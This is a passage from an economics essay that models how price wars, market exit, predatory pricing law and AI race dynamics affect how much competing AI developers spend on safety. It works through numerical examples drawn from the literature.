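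A safety program matters here if it shortens the time a firm could survive alone. Suppose a sole survivor the size of S or U would earn $10 billion this year before paying for safety, and $1 billion less each year after that. U could break even until the tenth year and S only until the ninth. That one-year difference is enough to make S leave as soon as competition becomes unprofitable. But if S were much smaller than U, it could survive longer on the remaining demand, and U would leave first. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that a large firm needs a surprisingly big cost advantage to outlast a small one. A small, careful developer might therefore survive a shrinking market even though it pays more for safety.

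The 1985 model's prediction that large firms leave first weakens if firms can shrink gradually. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990), large firms cut capacity first and keep cutting until they are the size of their smaller rivals. That is probably closer to AI, where a developer can rent fewer chips without closing. The evidence from older industries is mixed. *Exit from Declining Industries* (Lieberman, 1990) used data on 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small, contrary to the 1985 model. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close.

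### How other cost differences dilute selection

In the hidden-cost example, the firm with the higher loss leaves first, so a careful developer leaves first only when its loss is higher than its rival's. Developers also differ in what they pay for chips, how many researchers they employ and how much their customers spend, and these differences can easily be larger than the safety tax.

Suppose the rest of each firm's loss is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $3 billion. The difference between the two firms' losses then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or $4.24 billion. S's extra $1 billion is only 0.24 of that, so S has the higher loss 59% of the time. Even if the firm with the higher loss always left first, the tax would raise S's risk of leaving first only from 50% to 59%.

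The table gives this probability under other assumptions. The first column of results uses the $600 million tax that S would face if its safety work brought in $400 million.

| Standard deviation of each firm's other losses | Tax of $0.6 billion | Tax of $1 billion | Tax of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 80% | 92% | almost 100% |
| $1 billion | 66% | 76% | 98% |
| $3 billion | 56% | 59% | 76% |
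| $5 billion | 53% | 56% | 66% |

Selection is strong only if the safety tax is large compared with the other differences between firms. Shocks that hit every developer equally, such as a rise in chip prices, don't weaken it. An analyst should therefore measure how much developers' losses would differ without safety spending, which matters as much as the tax.

A 59% risk would also be very hard to distinguish from a 50% risk. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), an analyst would need more than 200 separate contests between a careful and a less careful firm, which is more than the AI market will produce.

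Differences in the prize can also weaken selection, because the outcome in the simple models depends only on how many years of losses each firm's prize would cover. If customers' trust made the market worth $72 billion to S, the prize would cover twelve years of its losses, the same as for U. S would then be at no disadvantage, even though it would still lose $1 billion a year more than U.

### Contests between more than two developers

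The two-firm models leave out most of the AI market, where five large American developers compete on price. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) models a contest in which *N* + *K* firms compete for *N* places. If firms stop paying the costs of competing once they leave, the *K* − 1 firms that value a place least drop out at once, even though no firm knows how much the others value one. The remaining *N* + 1 firms then fight until one more leaves. With five developers and room for two, two would leave immediately and the other three would fight for the two places.

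As Wang explains, a firm that needs several rivals to leave has almost no chance that they will all leave in the next moment. Suppose three exits are needed and a firm is within a short time ε of giving up. Waiting costs it an amount proportional to ε, but its chance of winning in that time is proportional to ε³, which is far smaller, so it does better to leave now. A long fight can therefore happen only when there is exactly one firm too many.

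If the five AI developers fitted this model and were in a war of attrition, the market would have to have room for four of them. If it has room for only two, something outside the model must be keeping the extra firms in, such as a rich parent company or the hope of a breakthrough. In the model, a safety tax that lowered the value of a place to S would also make S more likely to be among the firms that leave at once. But Klemperer and Bulow assume that firms look alike in advance. They acknowledge that if firms visibly differ, it may be more natural for all *K* surplus firms to leave immediately, in which case there is no war.

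The prediction changes if a firm must keep paying after it gives up. Klemperer and Bulow's example is a fight over a technical standard, where every firm suffers losses until the industry settles on one. In that case, each firm's exit time doesn't depend on how many others must leave or on what they do. A developer committed to years of computing contracts would be partly in this position, because leaving would save it less.

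When losses are known, the odd result from the two-firm game returns, and the more efficient firm is more likely to leave first. In Wang's example, three firms lose 3, 4 and 5 a year and one must leave. The most efficient firm leaves 52% of the time and the least efficient only 14%. If S faced two firms like U, and each firm valued one rival's departure at $60 billion, S would leave first 25% of the time, less than an equal share of 33%. But this equilibrium doesn't exist if one firm is too weak, which here means S losing $10 billion a year or more. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) describes equilibria of related contests in which only two players take part if costs can be ranked. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) studies a real market with more than two firms by adapting Fudenberg and Tirole's hidden-cost model to American movie theaters,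 but demand for theaters was declining.

### Growth, re-entry and a prize that may never come

Ghemawat and Nalebuff's argument requires a foreseeable date by which the large firm must leave, and there is no such date in AI because demand is growing. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) has a model that suits a young industry better. In their model, firms enter freely while they are small and have high costs. At random times, some discover how to produce at scale. As these firms grow, the remaining small firms gradually leave, and eventually several large firms share the market. In data on venture-funded American companies, Beraja and Buera found that the number of active firms in almost all digital and AI industries had peaked only in recent years, so most of the exits are probably still to come.

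In this model, a firm may stay in the market because it hopes to improve, whatever its rivals do. Suppose S has a 5% chance each year of a breakthrough worth $60 billion. That chance is worth $3 billion a year, which offsets half of S's losses, so S would wait even if U's exit rate were only 5%. The $1 billion safety tax reduces S's willingness to wait as much as losing 1.7 percentage points of its yearly chance of a breakthrough would. Safety research could therefore pay for itself if it made a breakthrough even slightly more likely.

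Beraja and Buera restrict their analysis to equilibria in which large firms never leave, so we can't use it to determine whether S or U would leave first once both are large. It does suggest looking for selection among small firms, since most exits are by firms that never reach scale, and a fixed cost such as safety testing takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Careful start-ups may therefore disappear well before any leading developer does, and a regulator who watches only the leaders would miss these exits.

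A company that has stopped building leading AI models might also hire researchers, rent chips and return once prices rise, although the older attrition models assume that exit is permanent. The chance of re-entry makes the prize smaller. Suppose the $60 billion consists of $6 billion a year in extra profit, valued at 10% interest. If a new rival appears after four years on average, the prize is worth only 6/(0.10 + 0.25), or about $17 billion. By the formula for known losses, the first exit should then come after about a year and a half instead of five and a half. If developers keep losing billions a year for much longer than that, either they expect re-entry to be difficult or they aren't waiting for each other to leave.

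Finally, there may be no prize. Makers of open-weight models could keep prices low even after most rivals leave, or a new technology could replace the current one before anyone profits. If both firms see a 50% chance of a $60 billion prize, the expected prize is $30 billion for each, and their exit rates double to 20% for U and 16.7% for S. The first exit comes sooner, but S's chance of outlasting U stays at 54.5% because the doubt affects both firms equally.

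Disagreement about the prize can matter more than the safety tax. Suppose S's investors put the chance at 50% and U's at 80%. The prize then covers five years of S's losses and 9.6 years of U's. If S canceled its whole safety program, the prize would still cover only six years of its losses.

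## Allowing for rich rivals and predatory pricing

In the models so far, S and U can go on losing money for as long as they think the prize is worth it, but real firms can run out of cash. Suppose each starts with $20 billion and can't raise more. S then runs out after 3.3 years and U after 4, so the safety tax shortens S's runway by eight months. With another $4 billion in reserves, S could last as long as U. In general, the extra reserves a firm needs equal its safety tax multiplied by the number of years it has to survive.

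If U had $100 billion instead, it would last 20 years. S could cancel its whole safety program and would still last only four.

### When both firms know who will run out first

In theory, even an eight-month handicap can decide the contest on the first day. Outlasting S would cost U at most $16.7 billion, far less than the $60 billion prize, so U will stay until S's money is gone. If S knows this, it should leave today and keep its $20 billion. If S had slightly more than $24 billion, it would outlast U, and U should leave today instead.

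The economist Lester Telser examined this kind of contest in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966). A firm with larger reserves can cut prices until its rival's cash runs out. But if both firms can foresee the result, they would do better to settle at once, for instance through a takeover. And if the poorer firm secures enough funding in advance, the richer one has no reason to attack.

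Price wars happen anyway, and uncertainty is one explanation. Jean-Pierre Benoit first modeled a monopolist and a possible entrant with limited funds, and found that the entrant never enters. *Financially Constrained Entry in a Game with Incomplete Information* (Benoit, 1984) supposes instead that the monopolist suspects the entrant is committed to fighting until its money runs out. The entrant then sometimes enters, and a price war may follow, which the monopolist sometimes abandons. So if S and U have already fought for a year, at least one of them is probably unsure of the other's cash or resolve.

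*Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, describes John McGee's 1958 objection to the idea that rich firms drive out poor ones. McGee argued that a large firm loses more from a price war than its small victim, because it cuts the price on many more sales. This objection is weaker when the rich firm is a newcomer that sells less than its rival. Suppose a newcomer sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $3 per million below cost, losing $300 million. An established developer that sells ten times as many tokens gives up $3 billion if it matches the newcomer by cutting its own price by $3 per million.

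### Why investors may not rescue a developer

If S would be profitable once the price war ended, investors should be willing to fund it until then. According to Bolton and colleagues, this is why economists mostly abandoned the simple deep-pocket theory. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, rebuilt the theory by explaining why investors may still refuse. Investors can't fully observe how well managers run a firm, so they threaten to stop funding it if its results are poor. The threat disciplines the managers, but it also gives a rival a reason to hurt the firm's results.

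Suppose S's backers will invest another $20 billion if S reduces its yearly loss to $4 billion, and S is on track to do so. A rival can stop the investment by cutting prices enough to cost S $2 billion that year, which would keep the loss at $6 billion. The backers could promise to invest regardless, but then S's managers would have less reason to control costs. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract is a compromise between the risk of predatory pricing and the risk of poor cost control.

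A contract that excused losses caused by a rival's price cuts would be hard to enforce. According to Bolton and colleagues, lenders often can't tell whether such price cuts or bad management caused a loss, and proving the cause in court is expensive and uncertain. S's investors might also blame the losses on the safety program, since it is a visible cost that managers chose.

Bolton and colleagues illustrate the theory with a cable television company that tried to enter Sacramento, California. It started with $6 million, built a network past 5,000 homes, and planned to expand with bank loans. The local monopolist cut its price to $1 a month for some customers and gave free color televisions to households that had signed up with the newcomer. The newcomer needed to connect 25% to 30% of the homes on its network to break even, but it connected only 170 and stopped expanding after eight months.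 The monopolist spent about $1 million on the campaign and estimated that it had avoided losses of $16.5 million a year. In an internal memo, it discussed sending a message to the newcomer's bankers.

AI developers meet some of the conditions for this strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside money, and their rivals know it. Google and Meta can pay for low prices out of advertising income. But the strategy works only if price cuts make investors less willing to fund the victim. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note from the investment-research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $34.5 billion through bonds in June to pay for chips. Lenders were evidently still willing to fund Anthropic then, though Rolfes warns that they also keep the price war going.

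### Fighting one rival to deter the next

A rich firm might also fight S to discourage other firms from entering. Reinhard Selten showed that this shouldn't work if every firm is rational and knows the others' payoffs. An incumbent gains nothing by fighting the last possible entrant, because there is nobody left to deter. The same reasoning then works backward to the first entrant, as it does in a contest with a fixed end date.

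A little uncertainty about the incumbent's payoffs reverses the result. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives an example in which an entrant gains half a unit if the incumbent gives way and loses half a unit if the incumbent fights. Entrants think there is a 10% chance that the incumbent benefits from fighting. Even an incumbent that loses by fighting would then fight early entrants to preserve that suspicion, so if there were 100 possible entrants, the first 97 would stay out. When the entrant also has a reputation to protect, both firms may keep fighting at a loss, as in a war of attrition.

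*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) similarly found that fighting early entrants can be rational even if each fight loses money on its own. A rich developer might therefore spend more on driving S out than S's exit alone is worth, if doing so also kept start-ups away.

Bolton and colleagues find this pattern in the early American telephone industry. In the 1890s a local company in Madison, Wisconsin, offered service at half the Bell company's price. Bell cut its rates to a quarter of their original level and kept them below cost for 13 years. The local company won far more customers but couldn't raise the money for long-distance lines, and it sold out to Bell at a loss. Another group that tried to start a telephone company in Milwaukee couldn't find funding. Low prices weren't the only cause, since Bell also refused to connect rivals to its network and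 pressured banks. Because toughness is easier to allege than to prove, Bolton and colleagues would accept a reputation argument in court only alongside evidence of another predatory strategy, such as an attack on a rival's funding.

### Low prices that reduce later costs

If a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, it may sell below cost today to lower its future costs. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan showed in 1994 that in such a market, intense early competition can end in monopoly.

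Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, separated the motives for a low price in a model of this kind. Selling more reduces a firm's own future costs and keeps its rival from learning from those sales. Each effect benefits the firm partly by making the rival more likely to leave. The narrowest of the paper's three definitions of a predatory incentive includes only this part of the benefit.

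Besanko and colleagues solved the model for a wide range of costs and levels of demand. Aggressive pricing followed by weaker competition was common, but the same costs and demand often allowed a much less aggressive outcome too. The firms' expectations determined which one occurred. If they believed that price cuts would drive a rival out, they cut prices deeply enough to do so.

They then recalculated the outcomes with firms that ignored their predatory incentives. Under the broadest definition of those incentives, later customers gained from lower prices and more competition, but early customers lost much of the benefit of the price war. Under the narrowest definition, both effects were smaller. A regulator who stops predatory pricing may therefore make AI more expensive for today's customers.

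*Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) turns older definitions of predation into tests for markets like this. The basic idea is to check whether the low price would still be profitable if it had no effect on the rival's survival. Suppose a developer loses $100 million by selling below cost. If the experience gained from those sales saves it $200 million next year, the low price is profitable even if every rival stays. If it saves only $50 million, the developer must expect another gain, possibly from a rival's exit.

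Not every fall in AI developers' costs comes from experience. Rolfes estimates that each generation of hardware and software makes models two to three times cheaper to serve. A developer that gets the same savings from research or better chips has less reason to sell below cost.

### Meta, Google and open-weight models

Predatory entry means entering a market at prices below cost to make established firms leave. Rolfes claims that Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost. In July, Meta charged $4.25 per million output tokens. Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million to serve, so at the $7 midpoint Meta would lose $2.75 on each million.

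The evidence for this is weak, because Rolfes applies the $7 figure to every model regardless of size. Woolf records that by September OpenAI was charging $0.50 for output from its small GPT-6 Luna model. It is much more likely that small models cost far less than $7 than that OpenAI was selling at a fourteenth of its cost. Providers also charge for input. In Rolfes' standard task, Meta would earn 7.5 cents from the 60,000 input tokens and 5.1 cents from the 12,000 output tokens.

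Rolfes favors an innocent explanation for Meta's price. Cheap AI can make the products that carry Meta's advertising more attractive, so Meta may gain from low prices even if every rival survives. In that case Meta's entry isn't predatory, although S would lose the same sales. Internal plans to raise prices once rivals had left would be evidence of predation.

Google listed its Gemini 3.1 Pro model at $2 for input and $12 for output, less than half of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8. But Google designs its own chips and avoids paying another chipmaker's markup. Even if output cost Google $7, it would keep 42% of the price, so the low price seems to reflect efficiency rather than predatory pricing.

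Free credits are harder to judge. Google offers some start-ups up to $500,000 of cloud computing, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In May, OpenAI offered each company in the Y Combinator start-up program $2 million of tokens in exchange for shares. Anthropic raised its free offer from $30,000 to $500,000 without asking for shares, and OpenAI then matched it. The two developers could give away $800 million of credits in a year.

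That total is at list prices. If serving a dollar's worth of tokens costs 30 cents, which is Rolfes' rough estimate for Anthropic's Opus, the credits would cost about $240 million to provide. They may be promotion rather than predation, since a start-up that builds its product on one developer's model may become a large paying customer. The developer can then recover its money without any rival leaving the market. Anthropic's offer also shows that a developer known for safety work may sell below cost, so low prices don't necessarily come from firms like U.

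Companies that host open-weight models needn't recover the cost of training, so they can make a profit at prices that are too low for S. DeepSeek released its V4 Flash model in April at $0.28 per million output tokens. A developer may publish a model so that outsiders improve it, or because the developer earns its money from cloud services or advertising. It would also struggle to recoup losses by raising prices later, because it can't recall a model that others have downloaded. But it could stop publishing new models after rivals had left, so open weights don't rule out a predatory plan.

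### The legal tests in the United States, Europe and China

American courts judge predatory pricing claims by a two-part test from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of cost and that it was likely to recoup the loss by charging more later.

Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker with 12% of the market, had sold unbranded cigarettes below average variable cost (the cost per unit, excluding fixed costs) for 18 months, until a smaller rival gave in and raised its prices. The rival's owner still lost the case, because the Court thought cigarette makers were unlikely to keep prices high together without an agreement. Bolton and colleagues counted 37 reported predatory pricing decisions in the next six years. Defendants won 34, and the parties settled the other three.

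Recoupment would be difficult to prove in AI as well. Suppose U gives up $5 billion a year for three years to drive S out. With 10% interest, that comes to $16.6 billion by the end. If S's exit then brings U $6 billion a year in extra profit, U needs almost three and a half years to recover that amount. If open-weight models hold prices down, U may never recover it. The same evidence would help Meta, since a firm that wants AI to stay cheap isn't planning to raise the price.

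The European Union's rule comes from the Court of Justice's 1991 judgment against AKZO, a chemicals company that had undercut a small British rival in flour additives to keep it out of the plastics business. The court treats a dominant firm's price as abusive if it is below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Regulators don't have to prove recoupment, so a case is easier to win than in the United States. But they must prove dominance, which protects a newcomer with few customers from such a case. Google's position in search might matter, because the court accepted in its 1996 *Tetra Pak* judgment that a firm dominant in one market can abuse that position in a closely linked one.

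China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant firms from selling below cost without a valid reason, and the country's Price Law forbids below-cost selling meant to drive out competitors. In October 2025, a revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law also barred online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. That rule fits shopping and delivery apps better than a developer that sets its own token prices. It isn't clear that regulators have applied any of these rules to AI models.

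### Why hidden serving costs make the price test hard

Bolton and colleagues would replace average variable cost with average avoidable cost, which is what a firm would have saved per unit by not making the extra sales. For AI, this cost depends largely on what else the developer could have done with its chips. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 for chips, $1 for power and operations, and $1 for developing the model, or $7 in all.

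| What counts as cost | Cost per million tokens | A price of $4.25 is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already paid for that would otherwise sit idle | $1 | above cost |
| Chips the developer could have rented out for $5 | $6 | below cost |
| All costs of the product, including development | $7 | below cost |

An outsider can't tell from a price list which row applies. Developers serve many requests at once on the same chips, so the cost per token falls when the chips are busy. Rolfes points out that a price cut funded by better use of the chips looks the same on the list as one funded by a subsidy.

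Subscriptions also obscure the price. An analysis reported by 凤凰网科技 found that a $200 monthly plan can cover up to $8,000 of tokens at list prices from Anthropic and up to $14,000 from OpenAI. If serving costs are 30% of list prices, each of the heaviest users would cost Anthropic $2,400 a month and OpenAI $4,200. The plans may still be profitable if most subscribers use far less, but only the developers know the average usage.

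Because delivering one more copy of software costs almost nothing, Bolton and colleagues prefer to measure its long-run average incremental cost, which includes research and development. Spending $1 billion to develop a model adds $1 per million tokens to this cost if the developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens, but $10 if it sells 100 trillion. The result therefore depends on a sales forecast, which a developer accused of predation has an incentive to inflate.

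The long-run measure also counts safety testing as a cost of the product, which puts S at a disadvantage. Suppose S and U each sell 1,000 trillion tokens a year and U's long-run cost is $6 per million. S's $1 billion safety program raises its cost to $7. At a price of $6.50, U is above its own cost and has a full defense against a claim of predatory pricing. If S matches that price, it loses 50 cents on every million tokens, and a regulator could accuse it of selling below cost if it were dominant.

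## Working out how much safety a competing firm chooses

So far, S has spent $1 billion a year on safety whatever its rivals did. But a developer can change its safety spending at any time, and competition may push it up or down long before any firm is close to leaving the market. Economists have built several models of this choice, most of them in 2026. Whether competition raises or lowers safety spending varies between the models, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what safety costs a firm and who suffers when it fails.

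### The original race model

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

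Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *ε*·*se*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two amounts are equal when

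*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or the teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions and five teams still run a 60% risk.

Knowing rivals' capabilities often increases the risk. With two teams, *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind.

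Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

In this model, safety slows teams down but doesn't cost them money. The teams have no customers and can't go bankrupt, so the model fits a race for one decisive prize better than it fits a market where firms sell tokens.

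### More firms and better-funded firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more and smaller firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

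Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026; two of the three economists work at this public policy school).

Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion. Otherwise, the winner gains $60 billion and the others get nothing. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100, or −$4 billion, and the expected value of a rival winning is −0.4 × 100, or −$40 billion. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each expects to be $36 billion better off as the firm that builds it.

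Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety depends on the critical size. In a market with few firms they make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety, but beyond the critical size they make it more dangerous. By the same logic, a price war, which drains resources from every developer at once, would delay AGI. It would also make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms and less dangerous in a crowded one.

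*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating investment as an option that a firm can use now or later. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Economists disagree about how the number of firms affects safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which is mainly about a common limit on research speed, Gan (2026) finds that more labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total danger depends on how hard labs race, not on how many there are. If every new lab adds danger, each lab may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Polborn (2025) instead finds that the danger comes from having a second competitor, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. In that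 model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last.

If S leaves, the market loses S's safety spending, but the remaining firms may also feel less pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with *μ* and *e* at 1, going from three teams to two raises each team's safety level from 0.33 to 0.5. In Polborn's model, the same exit would make the survivors more reckless. An analyst judging the exit therefore can't assume that the survivors will behave as they did before.

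### How far two firms advance before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and ask how far two such firms would go without an agreement.

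In the model, each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end all profits forever, and the risk of this depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

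Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. If the firm stops now, it earns a profit of *π* a year forever, which is worth *π*/*r* at a discount rate of *r*. If it advances for a short time *dt* first, its profit grows by a fraction *g*·*dt*, but it loses everything with probability *λ*·*dt*. Advancing therefore pays only while

*g* > *λ*

The discount rate drops out, so a patient firm stops no earlier than an impatient one.

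*g* depends on how far the rival got, which gives two bounds on the more advanced firm's technology. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, and the upper bound is where it would stop if its rival had stopped at the same level.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm with technology *x* facing a rival with technology *y* earns a profit proportional to

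*e*^(*βx*) × *e*^(*γx*)/(*e*^(*γx*) + *e*^(*γy*))

The first factor is the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology, and the fraction is the firm's share of that prize. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives *g* = *β* + *γ* × (the rival's share). The danger is *λ* = *λ₀e*^(*κT*), where *T* is the leading firm's technology. Let *β* = 0.3, *γ* = 1, *κ* = 0.4 and *λ₀* = 0.2.

For the upper bound, the firms are level and the rival's share is one half, so *g* = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The danger reaches 0.8 when *e*^(0.4*T*) = 4, which gives *T* = ln 4/0.4, or about 3.5. For the lower bound, the rival is at zero and its share is 1/(*e*^*T* + 1). The firm stops when

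0.3 + 1/(*e*^*T* + 1) = 0.2*e*^(0.4*T*)

Both sides equal about 0.43 when *T* is about 1.9. By then the firm already has 87% of the prize, so it can't win much more.

The probability of disaster before reaching *T* is 1 − exp[−0.5(*e*^(0.4*T*) − 1)]. We can use this to compare the competing firms with two firms that could make a binding agreement to stop together.

| Case | Technology at the stop | Chance of disaster by then |
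|---|---|---|
| Both firms bound to stop together at the best point | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound: the rival never advanced | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound: the firms are level | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms can't both stop before 1.9, because either would gain by going on alone. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they don't go past 3.5. A firm that stops at 3.5 knows its rival will stop too, because the rival would no longer gain by advancing alone. If it stopped earlier, the rival would carry on and take part of its share. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for moderate competition like this, both firms go to 3.5. If the prize were split evenly whatever the firms did (*γ* = 0), both bounds would fall to 1.0. Rivalry for shares therefore accounts for the whole increase in risk from 22% to 78%.

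These figures assume that the danger ends when the firms stop. If it instead stayed as high as it was when they stopped, a firm would compare *g* with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is how fast the danger is growing. In the example, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so two level firms with *g* at 0.8 would never find it worthwhile to stop. Firms that already face a severe permanent danger have little future profit left to protect.

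Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples includes market prices. Two firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers the cost of making it. Suppose a unit initially costs 1 to make, buyers would pay at most 5 for the first unit, and the danger is a constant 0.5. The upper bound is then 0.59, with a 25% chance of disaster. If buyers would pay at most 3, the bound rises to 1.10 and the chance to 42%. When demand is weak and margins are thin, the same cost saving raises profit by a larger proportion, so the firms take more risk to get it. Of these models, this one comes closest to linking low prices with recklessness, although both firms still make a profit.

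### What slow news and distrust do

A developer may not learn for months that a rival has stopped training larger models. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If news is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how slow it would have to be when a firm's profit grows at a rate *a* with its own technology and shrinks at a rate *b* with its rival's. Racing forever can be an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

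(*λ* − *a* + *b*)/(*ra*)

In the example, *λ* = 1, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1, so the delay would have to exceed 15 periods. While the firms race, a disaster occurs after only one period on average, so at these values slow news alone is unlikely to cause ruin.

With faster news, the firms do stop eventually, after a war of attrition over who stops second. The formula from the market exit game, *h* = *c*/*V*, helps explain how long this war lasts. The prize *V* is the lead a firm gains before it learns that its rival has stopped. If news arrives twice as fast, that lead is about half as large, so the firms give up about twice as quickly.

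In a price war, faster news wouldn't reduce the prize, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains the rival's customers no matter how soon it learns of the exit. A regulator could therefore shorten the contest over stopping by publishing what each developer is training, but that would do little to end a price war. Cash also matters less in the contest over stopping than in a price war, because both firms stay profitable unless there is a disaster.

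Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two periods, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9%, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects.
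- Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms both do it is below 5%.

These thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in the example that stopping is worthwhile even with a small chance that rivals will follow. If racing were less dangerous, a firm would need more confidence that its rivals would also stop.

Faster news can also keep firms from stopping when trust is low. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8%, both may stop at once when news takes three periods to arrive. When it takes one period, they never stop, because each loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither goes first. When it takes half a period, a firm can again risk stopping first, since a rational rival will soon follow.

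### Safety that customers pay for

In the race models, a firm gets ahead by cutting safety, but in Tsoy's model of one provider and several product firms, a safer product costs less to sell. For example, if the product firms are travel agencies with booking chatbots, an agency pays when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

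An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more. Some of those sales come from its rivals and are not a gain for the industry as a whole, but the agency still counts them as one, so it invests more in safety than is best for the industry. Suppose there are five agencies, their products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then has 53% more safety data than the industry optimum. With two agencies, the excess is 15%.

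But the standard used to measure the excess also changes with the number of firms. With five agencies in the market, each sells less than it would with two, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents and collects 17% less safety data. Competition can therefore give firms a stronger motive to outdo each other on safety while reducing how much each one spends on it.

The provider's position is closer to that of S and U. It earns from safety only through the fees it negotiates. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and its customers also do some safety training, it receives half of what its safety work is worth to them. Provider data also loses some of its usefulness when agencies apply it to their own tasks. If the data's value for those tasks grows with the square root of its amount, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the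 industry. Charging by the token increases the shortfall because it discourages agencies from using the model.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and covers smaller errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers. The main version has a single provider, so it can't show how a price war between providers would affect their safety work. The result is good evidence that rivalry can improve the kinds of safety that business customers notice and pay for, but it gives no reason to expect the same of screening for weapons instructions, whose failures would mostly harm outsiders.

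### Early release and the price of computing

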